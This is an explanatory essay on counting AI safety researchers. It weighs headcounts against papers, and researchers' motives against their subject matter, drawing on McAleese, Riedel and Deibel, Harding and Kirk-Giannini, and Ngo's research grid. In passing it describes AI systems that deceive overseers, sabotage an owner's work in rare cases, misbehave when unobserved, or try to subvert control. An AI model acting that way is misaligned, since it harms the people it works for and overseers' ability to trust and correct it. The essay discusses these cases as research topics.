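# Counting AI Safety Researchers by Motive or by Subject Matter

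## Why an estimate of the field needs a rule for who counts

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large-scale harm, including human extinction or permanent loss of control. The field has no membership list or agreed boundary, so people can only estimate its size, and published estimates differ several-fold.

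In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese put the total at about 400 people. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese listed safety organisations, estimated the staff of each, and arrived at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, a unit that combines part-time work into full-time jobs. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours cites this figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, but suspects it is an undercount and prefers "a few thousand people". Counts of publications are much higher. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, used a classifier trained to recognise the topic and reported about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023.

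These figures can all be honest, because the people who produced them counted different things. In 2022, McAleese defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and distinguished it from short-term problems such as the safety of self-driving cars. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown researchers deliberately went beyond existential risk. An engineer who publishes on why a car's vision system fails in fog could easily fall within the Georgetown count, but probably not within McAleese's.

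### Who uses the numbers

Most people who cite these figures want to know what one more person, or one more dollar, would achieve. Their reasoning runs through neglectedness: how little effort a problem already receives. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded problem usually finds less valuable work left to do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into a product of three factors:

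good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, and field size affects neglectedness. If N people already work on a problem, one more raises the effort by 1/N, so neglectedness falls as N rises. Growth from 400 people to 1,100 divides neglectedness by 2.75. Replacing the estimate of 1,100 with 3,000, one reading of "a few thousand", divides it by about 2.7 again, even though nobody has joined the field. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 points, one with 1,000 scores 6 and one with 10,000 scores 4. A rule that counted ten times as many people would lower AI safety's score by two points.

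Funders reason in much the same way. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists neglectedness, importance and tractability as criteria in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Its example is cancer, which causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times the annual research funding, or about twelve times as much per death. It also says that a cause need not be neglected if it is important enough, and that it now gives importance more weight than it used to.

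Career advisers use the number to encourage people to join the field. 80,000 Hours compares its few thousand people with the 3,000–4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organisation, and concludes that each additional person working on AI risks can make a bigger difference. The gap is probably real, but the comparison uses two different counting rules. It counts only people who focus on particular risks in AI, but includes all employees, such as accountants, at the other two organisations.

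Governments have started to spend on the same grounds. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) announced a fund of over £15 million to expand alignment research, which the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called "under-resourced". The institute says the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. In a separate grant call, it asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which applies neglectedness to a single project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to drive investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities. Checking whether it does requires a count of each field, and so a rule for each. Headcounts also appear in the press. In *Anthropic,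 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume, which would make a small headcount weak evidence that newcomers can do a lot. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm, but it accepts neglectedness as a good sign only where other people ignore the problem for bad reasons. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, collects several definitions of the term, including caring about a cause much more than the rest of society does, which a headcount cannot measure. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting effort on a solution, since a busy field can contain an approach that almost nobody is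 trying. Field size is still useful, but a total of 1,100 is only a starting point for deciding where to work or give.

The definition of the problem also matters, because narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could exploit this by redrawing the definition. Its framework also distinguishes direct effort by groups consciously focused on a problem from indirect effort by groups that are self-interested or working on something adjacent. In its example, few people research the causes of ageing specifically, but most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research.

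80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort and accounts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the direct effort solves less of the problem when most of the useful work is indirect. Neglectedness and solvability have to be based on the same count. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem directly and 9,000 contribute indirectly, all equally useful. Doubling the direct effort adds only a tenth to the total. Counting just the 1,000 therefore makes the problem look ten times as neglected as counting all 10,000, but roughly a tenth as solvable, so the two estimates of an extra person's value agree. Taking neglectedness from the small count and solvability from the large one overstates that value tenfold.

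### People, working time and papers

A headcount counts everyone equally, regardless of how much time they spend on safety. One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount spread over several people. In McAleese's example, two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on safety are two people and one FTE. If 200 engineers at a company each spend one day in five on safety, the headcount is 200 and the FTE figure is 40. Both figures are correct, so a journalist could report either.

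McAleese's 2022 total counted full-time equivalents (FTE) rather than people, because the aim was to measure research capacity. It treated anyone working on AI safety as a "researcher", including engineers and policy analysts. Working time is hard to observe from outside. When a reader found the 2025 post's figures for the big AI companies surprisingly small, McAleese conceded that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the effective total.

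The number of papers in a field is a measure of output, and it is hard to convert into a number of people. A paper may have one author or twenty, and some authors write far more than others. Lotka's law describes this variation. It states that the number of authors with x publications is roughly C/xⁿ, where C is the number with exactly one. McAleese fitted the law to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and got n = 2.3. If C is 80, that gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. These three groups total 102 people and 130 posts.

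Publication totals also accumulate over years, while a headcount describes one moment. The Georgetown figure averages about 7,500 articles a year, and converting that to a number of researchers would require a further assumption about how many articles a safety researcher writes and with how many co-authors. Counts of journal and conference papers also leave out work published in other forms. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) found 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and notes that a large part of safety research appears elsewhere, in preprints, reports and blog posts.

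### Four kinds of research

Arguments about who counts keep returning to four kinds of work. Suppose a household uses an AI system to fill in its tax return.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more things, or to do them better. Here it would let the system handle a harder tax return that includes foreign income and a small business.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. For example, if a household wants an honest tax return, an aligned system would not invent deductions to get a larger refund.

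Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A researcher might look for the internal steps that led the system to claim a home office.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help. For example, most people cannot audit a complicated tax return. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes one method, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can better judge which is telling the truth. In the tax case, one system might defend each deduction while the other challenges it.

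These categories have unclear boundaries, and the totals change depending on where they are drawn. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities. McAleese's figure was "far lower" because McAleese would count only people who push the state of the art forward. The often-quoted ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers therefore also depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher, which people seldom specify when they quote it.

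The term "alignment" raises a similar problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several meanings of the term. In the simplest, a system is aligned if it does what we want, and aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks. By that definition, a researcher who reduces the tax system's arithmetic errors would be doing both alignment and capabilities research.

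### Two criteria

Most ways of deciding who counts use one of two rules. Under the intent criterion, a person or project counts if the goal is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Under the content criterion, work counts if its subject matter is relevant to AI safety, whatever the motive.

Crossing motive with topic gives four cases:

| | Topic relevant to AI safety | Topic not relevant to AI safety |
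|---|---|---|
| **Aims to reduce catastrophic risk** | A researcher who fears losing control of AI and studies how to detect deception by models | A researcher who trains more powerful models at a company they consider careful, hoping it will stay ahead of reckless rivals |
| **Does not aim to reduce catastrophic risk** | An academic who studies the inside of a medical model so that doctors can trace its errors | An engineer who makes an image generator faster so that it will sell better |

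Both criteria include the researcher who studies deception and exclude the engineer with the image generator. But the intent criterion includes the researcher at the careful company and excludes the academic, while the content criterion does the reverse.

An intent count and a content count of the same population, in the same unit, both include people who have the motive and work on the topic. The difference between the counts is therefore the number of people with only the motive minus the number with only the topic. The totals could match even if the counts include quite different people, so agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

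The choice between motive and subject matter is also separate from the choice between counting people and counting papers. Someone could ask researchers who publish papers about their motives, or sort a company's staff by the subject of their work. In practice, people who care about motive have mostly counted staff, and people who care about subject matter have mostly counted papers. McAleese's 1,100 staff and Georgetown's 45,000 papers differ in criterion, unit and the years they cover, so subtracting one from the other does not show how many researchers work on safety topics for other reasons.

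Real people also fit the table less neatly than the examples do. Someone may study interpretability out of curiosity, for the salary and from some worry about catastrophe, so anyone using the intent criterion has to decide how much worry is enough. Relevance also comes in degrees. A method for catching a model's mistakes might matter a great deal for controlling advanced AI, or hardly at all. Anyone who counts researchers is setting cutoffs like these, even if they don't state them.

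## Counting people by their aim

Anyone who applies the intent criterion has to decide whose aim matters, which harms the aim must concern, and how important it must be among a person's reasons.

People involved in the same research can have different aims. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes grants that Elon Musk seeded with $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Manuela Veloso, a grant winner and past president of a leading AI association, described the funded research as increasing the transparency of robotic systems. The project counts as AI safety by Musk's aim, at least in a broad sense. Veloso's aim is less clear, since people want transparent robots for many reasons. An employer's aim can also differ from that of its researchers. For example, a company might set up a safety team to reassure its customers and then staff it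 with people who fear human extinction.

It is also unclear which harms should count. Someone who corrects a medical system that gives women worse advice is reducing harm from AI, but hardly preventing a catastrophe. *Alignment and Safety Part One* objects to the current use of "AI safety" as shorthand for safety from existential risk, because the term covers more. Neither usage is the original, though. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety engineering, where safety traditionally meant avoiding unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment. They argue that the word has since stretched to cover existential risk, as well as social injustice and milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing.

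How strong a motive must be to qualify can change the count a great deal. Suppose a lab has ten researchers. Two work there only to reduce catastrophic risk, three mainly for that reason, and four give it some weight alongside salary and curiosity, while the tenth never thinks about it. The lab has two safety researchers if reducing catastrophic risk must be the sole reason, five if it must be the main one, and nine if it only has to contribute.

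The criterion has 24 versions, given four possible parties (researcher, project, employer and funder), two ranges of harm and three strengths. An estimate of "people working to reduce AI risk" could be based on almost any of the 24.

### A bibliography with a rule about motive

The clearest written rule comes from Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), which roughly means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The database includes about 360 formal publications that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and about 570 other items, including older work and blog posts.

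To be included in the database, a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from TAI, and its content must substantively inform that challenge. The database leaves out papers that have only the motive or only the relevant content. A paper doesn't have to mention TAI to qualify.

Riedel and Deibel require the motive because far too many papers are "merely relevant to safety". They give the example of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that a car's vision system misreads. The topic matters for safety, since it is hard to rely on a system that anyone can trick. But Riedel and Deibel attribute this research to interest in capabilities and near-term safety, and including all of it would make the papers they wanted to collect hard to find. They had a similar but smaller problem with their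 lists of most-cited papers, where borderline work on self-driving cars or interpretability can dominate because it has a wider audience.

They also wanted to support researchers motivated by TAI safety and help them find each other's work. Selecting by motive makes sense for that purpose, just as a directory of climate campaigners would leave out most meteorologists, but it would be a poor way to compile a list of everything useful to know.

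Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motive is "inherently subjective". Accepting only papers that mention TAI would have been less subjective, but it would have excluded papers whose authors leave it out for the sake of appearances. They instead judged motive themselves and asked readers to report mistakes.

### Sincerity and the counterfactual test

The database also excludes a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without concern about TAI safety. This counterfactual test can give a different result from a sincerity test, which would depend on whether the researcher really wants to reduce the risk.

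A researcher who studies how language models store facts might sincerely worry about catastrophe and hope her work will help prevent it. But if she loved the puzzle before she heard of the risk and would have published the same papers anyway, they fail the counterfactual test.

A student who never thinks about catastrophe might write a thesis on deceptive models because a worried donor offers a scholarship for it. He lacks the aim, but the thesis exists because of the donor's concern. Whether it passes depends on whose concern we imagine removing, which Riedel and Deibel don't specify. Removing only the student's changes nothing, since he has none, but removing everyone's would eliminate the scholarship and therefore the thesis. Riedel and Deibel's separate requirement of direct motivation might still exclude the thesis.

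People with two sufficient reasons are harder to classify. Suppose someone would do a safety job out of fear of catastrophe even if it paid badly, and would also do it for the salary without the fear. The test excludes this person because they would do the work without the fear, even though the fear would have been enough on its own. Better pay and more prestige probably put more people in this position, so a count based on what each researcher would do without the concern could fall even though nobody cares any less. Asking whether the concern would have been enough by itself avoids this, but it also counts researchers who would have done the same work out of curiosity.

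The counterfactual test checks whether work depends on the concern, which is close to what someone judging neglectedness wants to know. But nobody can observe the world without the concern, so in practice an outsider applying the test has to ask whether the topic has another obvious sponsor. Carmakers would pay for research on the safety of self-driving cars in any case, while few people outside AI safety need a decision theory for superhuman machines. Riedel and Deibel generally exclude papers on the first topic and include papers on the second. So a test of motive, applied to strangers' papers, becomes largely a judgement about subject matter.

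### Counting money by aim

Seb Farquhar had already counted funding by motive. For AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. They totalled $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with about $9.1 million forecast for 2017. These totals excluded anyone who worked on verification (proving that a system meets its specification), auditing or transparency "for other reasons".

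Farquhar's reasons for excluding work were more practical than Riedel and Deibel's. Mainstream computer scientists do much of the excluded work, and its relevance and cost are harder to determine. Farquhar accepted that this work might prove relevant, so the total doesn't show that it was worthless. But people remember a total better than the caveats in its footnotes. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay arguing that such estimates overlook useful academic work, lists the $9.09 million forecast among the numbers that had helped convince its author to prioritise AI safety.

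Farquhar selected projects that called themselves AI safety or that people in the field identified as such. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant share of their work. The estimate of industry spending was rougher, based on conversations about how researchers spent their time and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. Farquhar warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI might then cost about ten times as much. Some of the growth in total spending could therefore come from researchers moving to better-paid jobs without changing their aim.

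### Catastrophe or any harm

The most developed case for a broader aim is *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini. It proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This criterion sets no minimum size of harm, so research on biased hiring software counts alongside research on AI that escapes human control. It excludes work with other goals, such as a study of who may legitimately hold power over AI, or a method meant only to explain a refused loan to the applicant, not to prevent future errors.

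They choose between definitions by asking what a concept of AI safety is for. In their view, it should explain why the central research programmes belong to one field, and it should help reduce the harms that AI causes. They argue that restricting the field to catastrophic harms from future systems serves both purposes badly.

Their argument about explanation is that a definition that counts only researchers who aim to prevent catastrophe would divide technical safety work arbitrarily. Most of this work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability or training on human preferences have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

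Some evidence supports the premise. *Whose Safety? (2026)* used language models to classify papers under a fairly narrow definition of safety, which focused on highly capable systems and put ethics and reliability in separate categories. Even so, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. The other 28% covered topics more closely linked to catastrophe, such as biological risk, dangerous capabilities and scheming by models, along with research on control.

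However, the premise supports a broader conclusion than Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. A method that works equally well against small and large harms also works whether or not its user cares about harm. An engineer who examines a model's internals to make it cheaper to run may do the same experiment as a colleague who wants to prevent accidents, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition includes only the colleague. If it is arbitrary to separate identical experiments by the size of the harm researchers have in mind, it seems about as arbitrary to separate them by whether researchers have harm in mind at all. This supports the content criterion at least as much as it supports a broader aim.

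The claim that work on social and catastrophic harms is continuous is also open to question. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers in subfields that discuss "alignment" often use the same terms for work that differs in motive and scope. This makes it harder to argue that the broad definition describes one existing field, though it doesn't refute Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who say the problems are continuous and regret that the researchers are divided.

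For their second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine different research communities. In one, people rank projects purely by how much harm they expect them to reduce. In another, people automatically give lower priority to present or non-catastrophic harms, and policymakers consult fewer experts on those harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent more harm. They add that a focus on catastrophe creates a kind of gatekeeping, because anyone who experiments on current models has to argue that the lessons will carry over to future ones, and mostly people who already accept the focus will be willing to do that. They also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

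The gatekeeping worry is reasonable, but the comparison is nearly true by construction, because a community that ranks everything by merit will naturally beat one that ranks only some things that way. Real funders with a broad remit might follow fashion or prefer the harms that are easiest to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue from plausibility, but evidence on how broadly and narrowly defined fields behave would be more convincing. They also overstate what the narrow definition requires when they say that work on present systems would have to be shown to reduce catastrophic risk. The intent criterion only requires researchers to be trying to reduce it, even if they are wrong about whether their results will carry over.

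They consider the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes, and answer that work on catastrophic harms would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't. So the disagreement is partly about how large the risk is, which no definition can settle.

Defenders of the narrower aim can best reply by conceding most of this. Perhaps researchers on all kinds of harm should share conferences and funders, and "AI safety" should be the name for all of their work. Somebody may still want to know how many people are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. A hospital can count its cancer specialists without denying that cancer is continuous with the rest of medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini extend their objection to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label, but counting the people who work on that risk doesn't require treating their work as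 a separate discipline.

The reply is stronger if researchers' aims strongly affect how much they contribute to solving a problem. In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a reader called Buck argued that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably contribute little to its core problems. Another commenter thought it would be weird to say that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. The analogy shows that research can be relevant to a problem but do little to solve it, though it fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A zoologist who tracks migrating geese does very different work from a welfare campaigner, while two interpretability researchers with different aims may do nearly the same work. The more common such overlap is, the more a narrow count misses.

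### Three cases that test the criterion

Suppose two teams build the same tool, which reads a model's internal activity and flags statements that the model represents as false. They use the same data and get the same results. One paper's introduction discusses future systems that deceive their overseers, and the other's discusses chatbots that mislead shoppers. If a project must aim to prevent catastrophe to be counted, only the first counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a similar pair to argue that framing is independent of the research contribution. This seems right for a finished paper, since people can use the tool without reading either introduction.

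The aims may matter more for what the teams do next. The team worried about deception might test whether a model can learn to evade the tool, while the other might end its work once customers no longer complain. An aim can shape years of decisions but barely show in any one paper, so the intent criterion suits people and long projects better than individual publications.

A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities might become convinced that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, but keep running the same tests because she likes her colleagues and needs the salary. A count based on researchers' own aims would then fall by one, even though her work hasn't changed. Counting by the project's aim would keep her in the total, which gives a better picture of the work under way.

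Her change of mind could still matter later if she leaves for a better-paid job in advertising, or quietly drops a tedious check that her manager doesn't require. Motives are therefore relevant to forecasting how many experienced people the field will have in five years, but they matter little for measuring this year's research effort.

Finally, a man might believe that AI will turn hostile unless its training text contains enough poetry, and spend 40 hours a week adding poems to datasets. Counting by intent alone would make him a full-time safety researcher, as would Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition if his project counts as research. Riedel and Deibel would exclude him because his work doesn't substantively inform the problem.

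Lack of success can't be a reason to exclude someone who aims at AI safety from the count. A chemist whose cancer drug fails in trials was still doing cancer research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that alignment researchers generally don't believe current research is on track to solve alignment, so a rule that required success might leave very few of them. A milder condition is that informed people can see some plausible route from the work to the goal. Applying it requires judging the subject matter, so a usable intent criterion must depend at least a little on what the work is about.

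### Evidence about motives

Aims are private, so anyone who counts by them has to infer them from something else. Published headcounts mostly use the employer, which can miss a lot. Of the 82 formal technical papers from 2020 in Riedel and Deibel's database, 32 came from outside the organisations they listed as safety-focused, and they had not searched comprehensively outside those organisations.

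The simplest alternative is to count people who describe themselves as AI safety researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9% of whom described themselves as AI safety researchers or professionals. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), this group averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. People who use the label do seem more concerned about these risks, although the group contained only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of the people who held this view evidently worked on something other than AI safety.

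A self-description can also express membership of a social group. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* reports a suggestion that "AI safety" is a community more than a concept. If so, a professor who fears catastrophe but has never met anyone in that community may not use the label, while a newcomer to it with vaguer worries might. Farquhar's method has the same weakness, because it accepted projects that claimed the label or that insiders named. Questions about research area give even less information about motive. The questionnaire for *Studying People to Study AI (2026)*, for example, groups alignment, interpretability and model training in one "technical" category.

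Papers often state a motivation, but these statements can be misleading. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP (2021)*, a survey of methods for explaining language systems, names safety as a strong motivation for interpretability, along with ethics, accountability and scientific understanding. It uses "safety" to mean that a deployed model performs within expectations. A search for papers that cite safety as a motivation would therefore include work on ordinary product reliability. It would also miss researchers who, as Riedel and Deibel noted, avoid mentioning TAI for appearance's sake.

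Funding is a similarly unreliable sign of motive. Applicants have an incentive to describe their research in the funder's terms, so a grant for preventing catastrophe is weak evidence that the recipient cares about preventing one. A researcher who does care may be supported by a general science grant or a teaching salary.

Venue is better evidence when a site exists for a particular purpose. The Alignment Forum's introduction says that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced, and people who post there probably take the idea seriously. But many people who share the aim never post. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* compares several lists of roughly the same community from around 2020. It counts 94 people who had posted on the forum since late 2018, only 37 of them full-time as far as its author knew. An annual research review covered about 110 researchers,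 an 80,000 Hours discussion group had 400 members, and a public database listed 778 people, with many false positives. The largest list is about eight times the size of the smallest, although each was supposed to give some indication of how many people shared the aim.

A survey could avoid these problems by asking people why they do their work, but no published survey seems to have asked this of a broad sample of AI safety researchers. Berg and colleagues surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through the forum LessWrong, about their demographics, personality, moral values and views on the field. They suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may partly explain people's interest in AI safety, but this is their interpretation of personality scores.

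*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use. The 3% is a poor basis for estimating how many researchers are motivated by existential risk, even though it would equal about 5,000 of the 165,226 authors in the pool from which the survey drew its sample. A person who worries most about extinction may work on image compression, and some alignment researchers may worry most about criminals. Only 7.6% of the people invited responded, and they may not be typical. The result also depends heavily on the question. The 3% is far below Field's 77%, but it is much easier to agree that researchers should be concerned about a risk than to name it as one's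 greatest worry.

*Why They're Worried (2023)* did ask about motives. It interviewed experts about why they had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but signing a letter takes a few minutes and is a much smaller commitment than choosing a job. A comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a closer match, a survey of 70 people on attitudes to arguments about AI risk, or "what converted you". Its organisers offered to share the results privately. Even this survey asked how people came to believe in the risk, not why they chose their jobs.

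A direct survey could over-represent the people most committed to the cause, since they might be the most likely to reply. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives a similar warning about its own sample, in which 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk responded. Asking people whether they would change jobs if they became convinced that catastrophe was very unlikely would at least separate concern from curiosity and salary as motives. But people would be guessing what they would do, and staff at an organisation that exists to prevent catastrophe would have a reason to say yes because it sounds better.

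## Counting work by its subject matter

Counting by subject matter avoids having to infer motives, because a reader can usually tell what a paper is about without knowing why it was written. It still requires a list of relevant topics and a rule for how central those topics must be, since many papers on other subjects end with a paragraph about misuse.

Being relevant to safety is different from contributing to it. Under the effect criterion, work counts if it reduces risk, whatever its motive or topic. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about knots, and engineers later use it to show that an AI system can't switch off its own monitoring. The theorem counts by its effect but not by its content. Now suppose a team publishes a detector for deceptive models. The detector works in tests but fails in use, and a company trusts it enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.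 The detector counts by its content, even though it increased risk.

Most people who ask about the size of the field would probably rather know its effect. But a paper's effects may take decades to appear, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Predicting those effects is about as hard. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort papers by topic but did not score them for relevance to existential risk, because language models were poor at judging this and people's judgements could conflict.

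### Ngo's argument against sorting research by impact

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a fuller case in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo accepts that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems, since people can ask both whether a system does what they want and what it can do. But he gives three reasons why the words don't work for research, where people call a project alignment research to the extent that it can make AI more aligned.

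Good research often has unforeseen effects. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that apply to objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects major advances in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful, and points out that alignment researchers have already made AI more capable, for example through RLHF (training a model towards outputs that people rate highly).

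Experts also disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is very difficult are more likely to see most existing research as useless or harmful, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, does. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has defended work on RLHF and on language models that act as agents. Two people could agree about how a paper will affect the next generation of models and still disagree about whether it reduces the risk.

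Most machine-learning research fits neither category. It improves performance on fairly narrow tasks, such as spotting cracks in a pipe, in ways that are unlikely to carry over to general systems. Ngo calls this applications research. Because so many companies do applications research, Ngo considers some popular comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. The same objection would apply to Todd's figure of more than 100,000 capabilities researchers if most of them work on applications.

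The first two reasons are strong objections to judging papers one at a time but weaker objections to judging large groups of them, since a type of research can be useful on average even if nobody can predict which project will matter. Ngo's own proposal depends on this being true.

### A grid based on properties of the work

Ngo looks for properties that make research more likely to help prevent misalignment, and settles on two.

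One feature of safety research is attention to the worst case. Most machine-learning research improves average performance, but a model could behave well in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and sabotage its owner's work in the other. Such failures are hard to study because they are rare, and a model may misbehave mainly when it expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares the problem to cybersecurity. Ideally all software engineers would build security into their products, but in practice this seldom happens unless security is some team's main priority.

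The other property is a scientific approach, particularly one that studies cognition. Ngo borrows a distinction from psychology, where behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner described patterns of behaviour and avoided claims about inner mental states. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that a set of learned responses couldn't explain how people handle sentences they have never encountered. In Ngo's view, machine learning is now about where psychology was in the 1950s. Researchers can rely on cataloguing behaviour when tasks are narrow, but when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, they need to know something about what happens inside it to predict what it will do next.

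Combining the two properties produces a grid, which Ngo fills with typical examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

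Scaling means building bigger models, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions. AI control is the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The pessimistic case falls between the average and worst cases. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left, with a spectrum between them.

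This is a content criterion because someone can place a paper in the grid without knowing its author's motives or waiting for its consequences. The justification for the grid still depends on effects, because people would have little reason to sort papers this way if worst-case, cognitivist research turned out to be no better than other research at preventing misalignment.

Counting with a spectrum also requires a cutoff. For example, each type of research could get one point for every step down or to the right, so that scaling scores 0 and agent foundations 4. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives paper counts for several of these topics at three leading conferences. A cutoff of 4 points includes only the 27 papers on agent foundations. A cutoff of 3 adds 9 papers on control and some or all of the 657 on interpretability, depending on how many are mechanistic, for a total between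 36 and 693. A cutoff of 2 adds the rest of interpretability, 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 164 on scalable oversight, for a total of 1,155, about forty times the total at a cutoff of 4.

Ngo admits that where each topic is placed is subjective. Adversarial robustness, for example, has been studied with plenty of rigorous science, but Ngo classifies it as engineering because the best defences seem fairly improvised.

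A later review of Ngo's post agrees with its general direction but proposes changing the axes. It would replace "cognitivist" with "gears-level", which describes research that explains the mechanism behind a result. Someone can study a model's internals and still learn only that increasing one setting improves the score, which the reviewer would call surface-level. The review would also replace "worst-case" with "robust", because it is unclear which situations an average covers. Developers need a robust method if even one failure is unacceptable, but a fragile one is good enough if they can fix the system after each failure.

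The reviewer then adds two axes. "Two-body" research covers both the AI and the humans it should serve, who are often confused about their own preferences. "Precise" research makes mathematical and preferably quantitative statements. Precision isn't enough by itself, because laws that predict how performance improves with scale are precise but don't explain why it improves. These changes would probably alter a count. For example, a mathematical theory of human preferences has no obvious place in Ngo's grid, since it needn't study neural networks, but it would rate highly on the reviewer's axes.

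### A definition for the whole literature

Ngo's grid is a tool for thinking about research priorities. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) needed a definition it could apply to more than a million papers. ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems carry out their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects.

ETO uses "intended functions" to mean the functions intended by the people who create or deploy the AI system, not by the researcher. If a carmaker wants its cars to avoid pedestrians, a study of why the cars sometimes hit them is safety research, even if the scientist did it only because the problem was interesting. Developers often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes that they don't want their systems to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as discriminating illegally between loan applicants.

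ETO's broad definition ordinarily includes explainability, robustness to hostile, noisy or unfamiliar inputs, goal specification, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the monitoring, control and testing of deployed systems. It also includes methods for implementing a particular idea of fairness, AI that cooperates well with people, and measures outside the system, such as governance and user training.

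A count by subject matter ordinarily leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most work on privacy, surveys and statistics about the field, and the use of AI against problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime. The link to safety must be direct, so general improvements in accuracy or efficiency don't count either, even though a more accurate system may well be safer.

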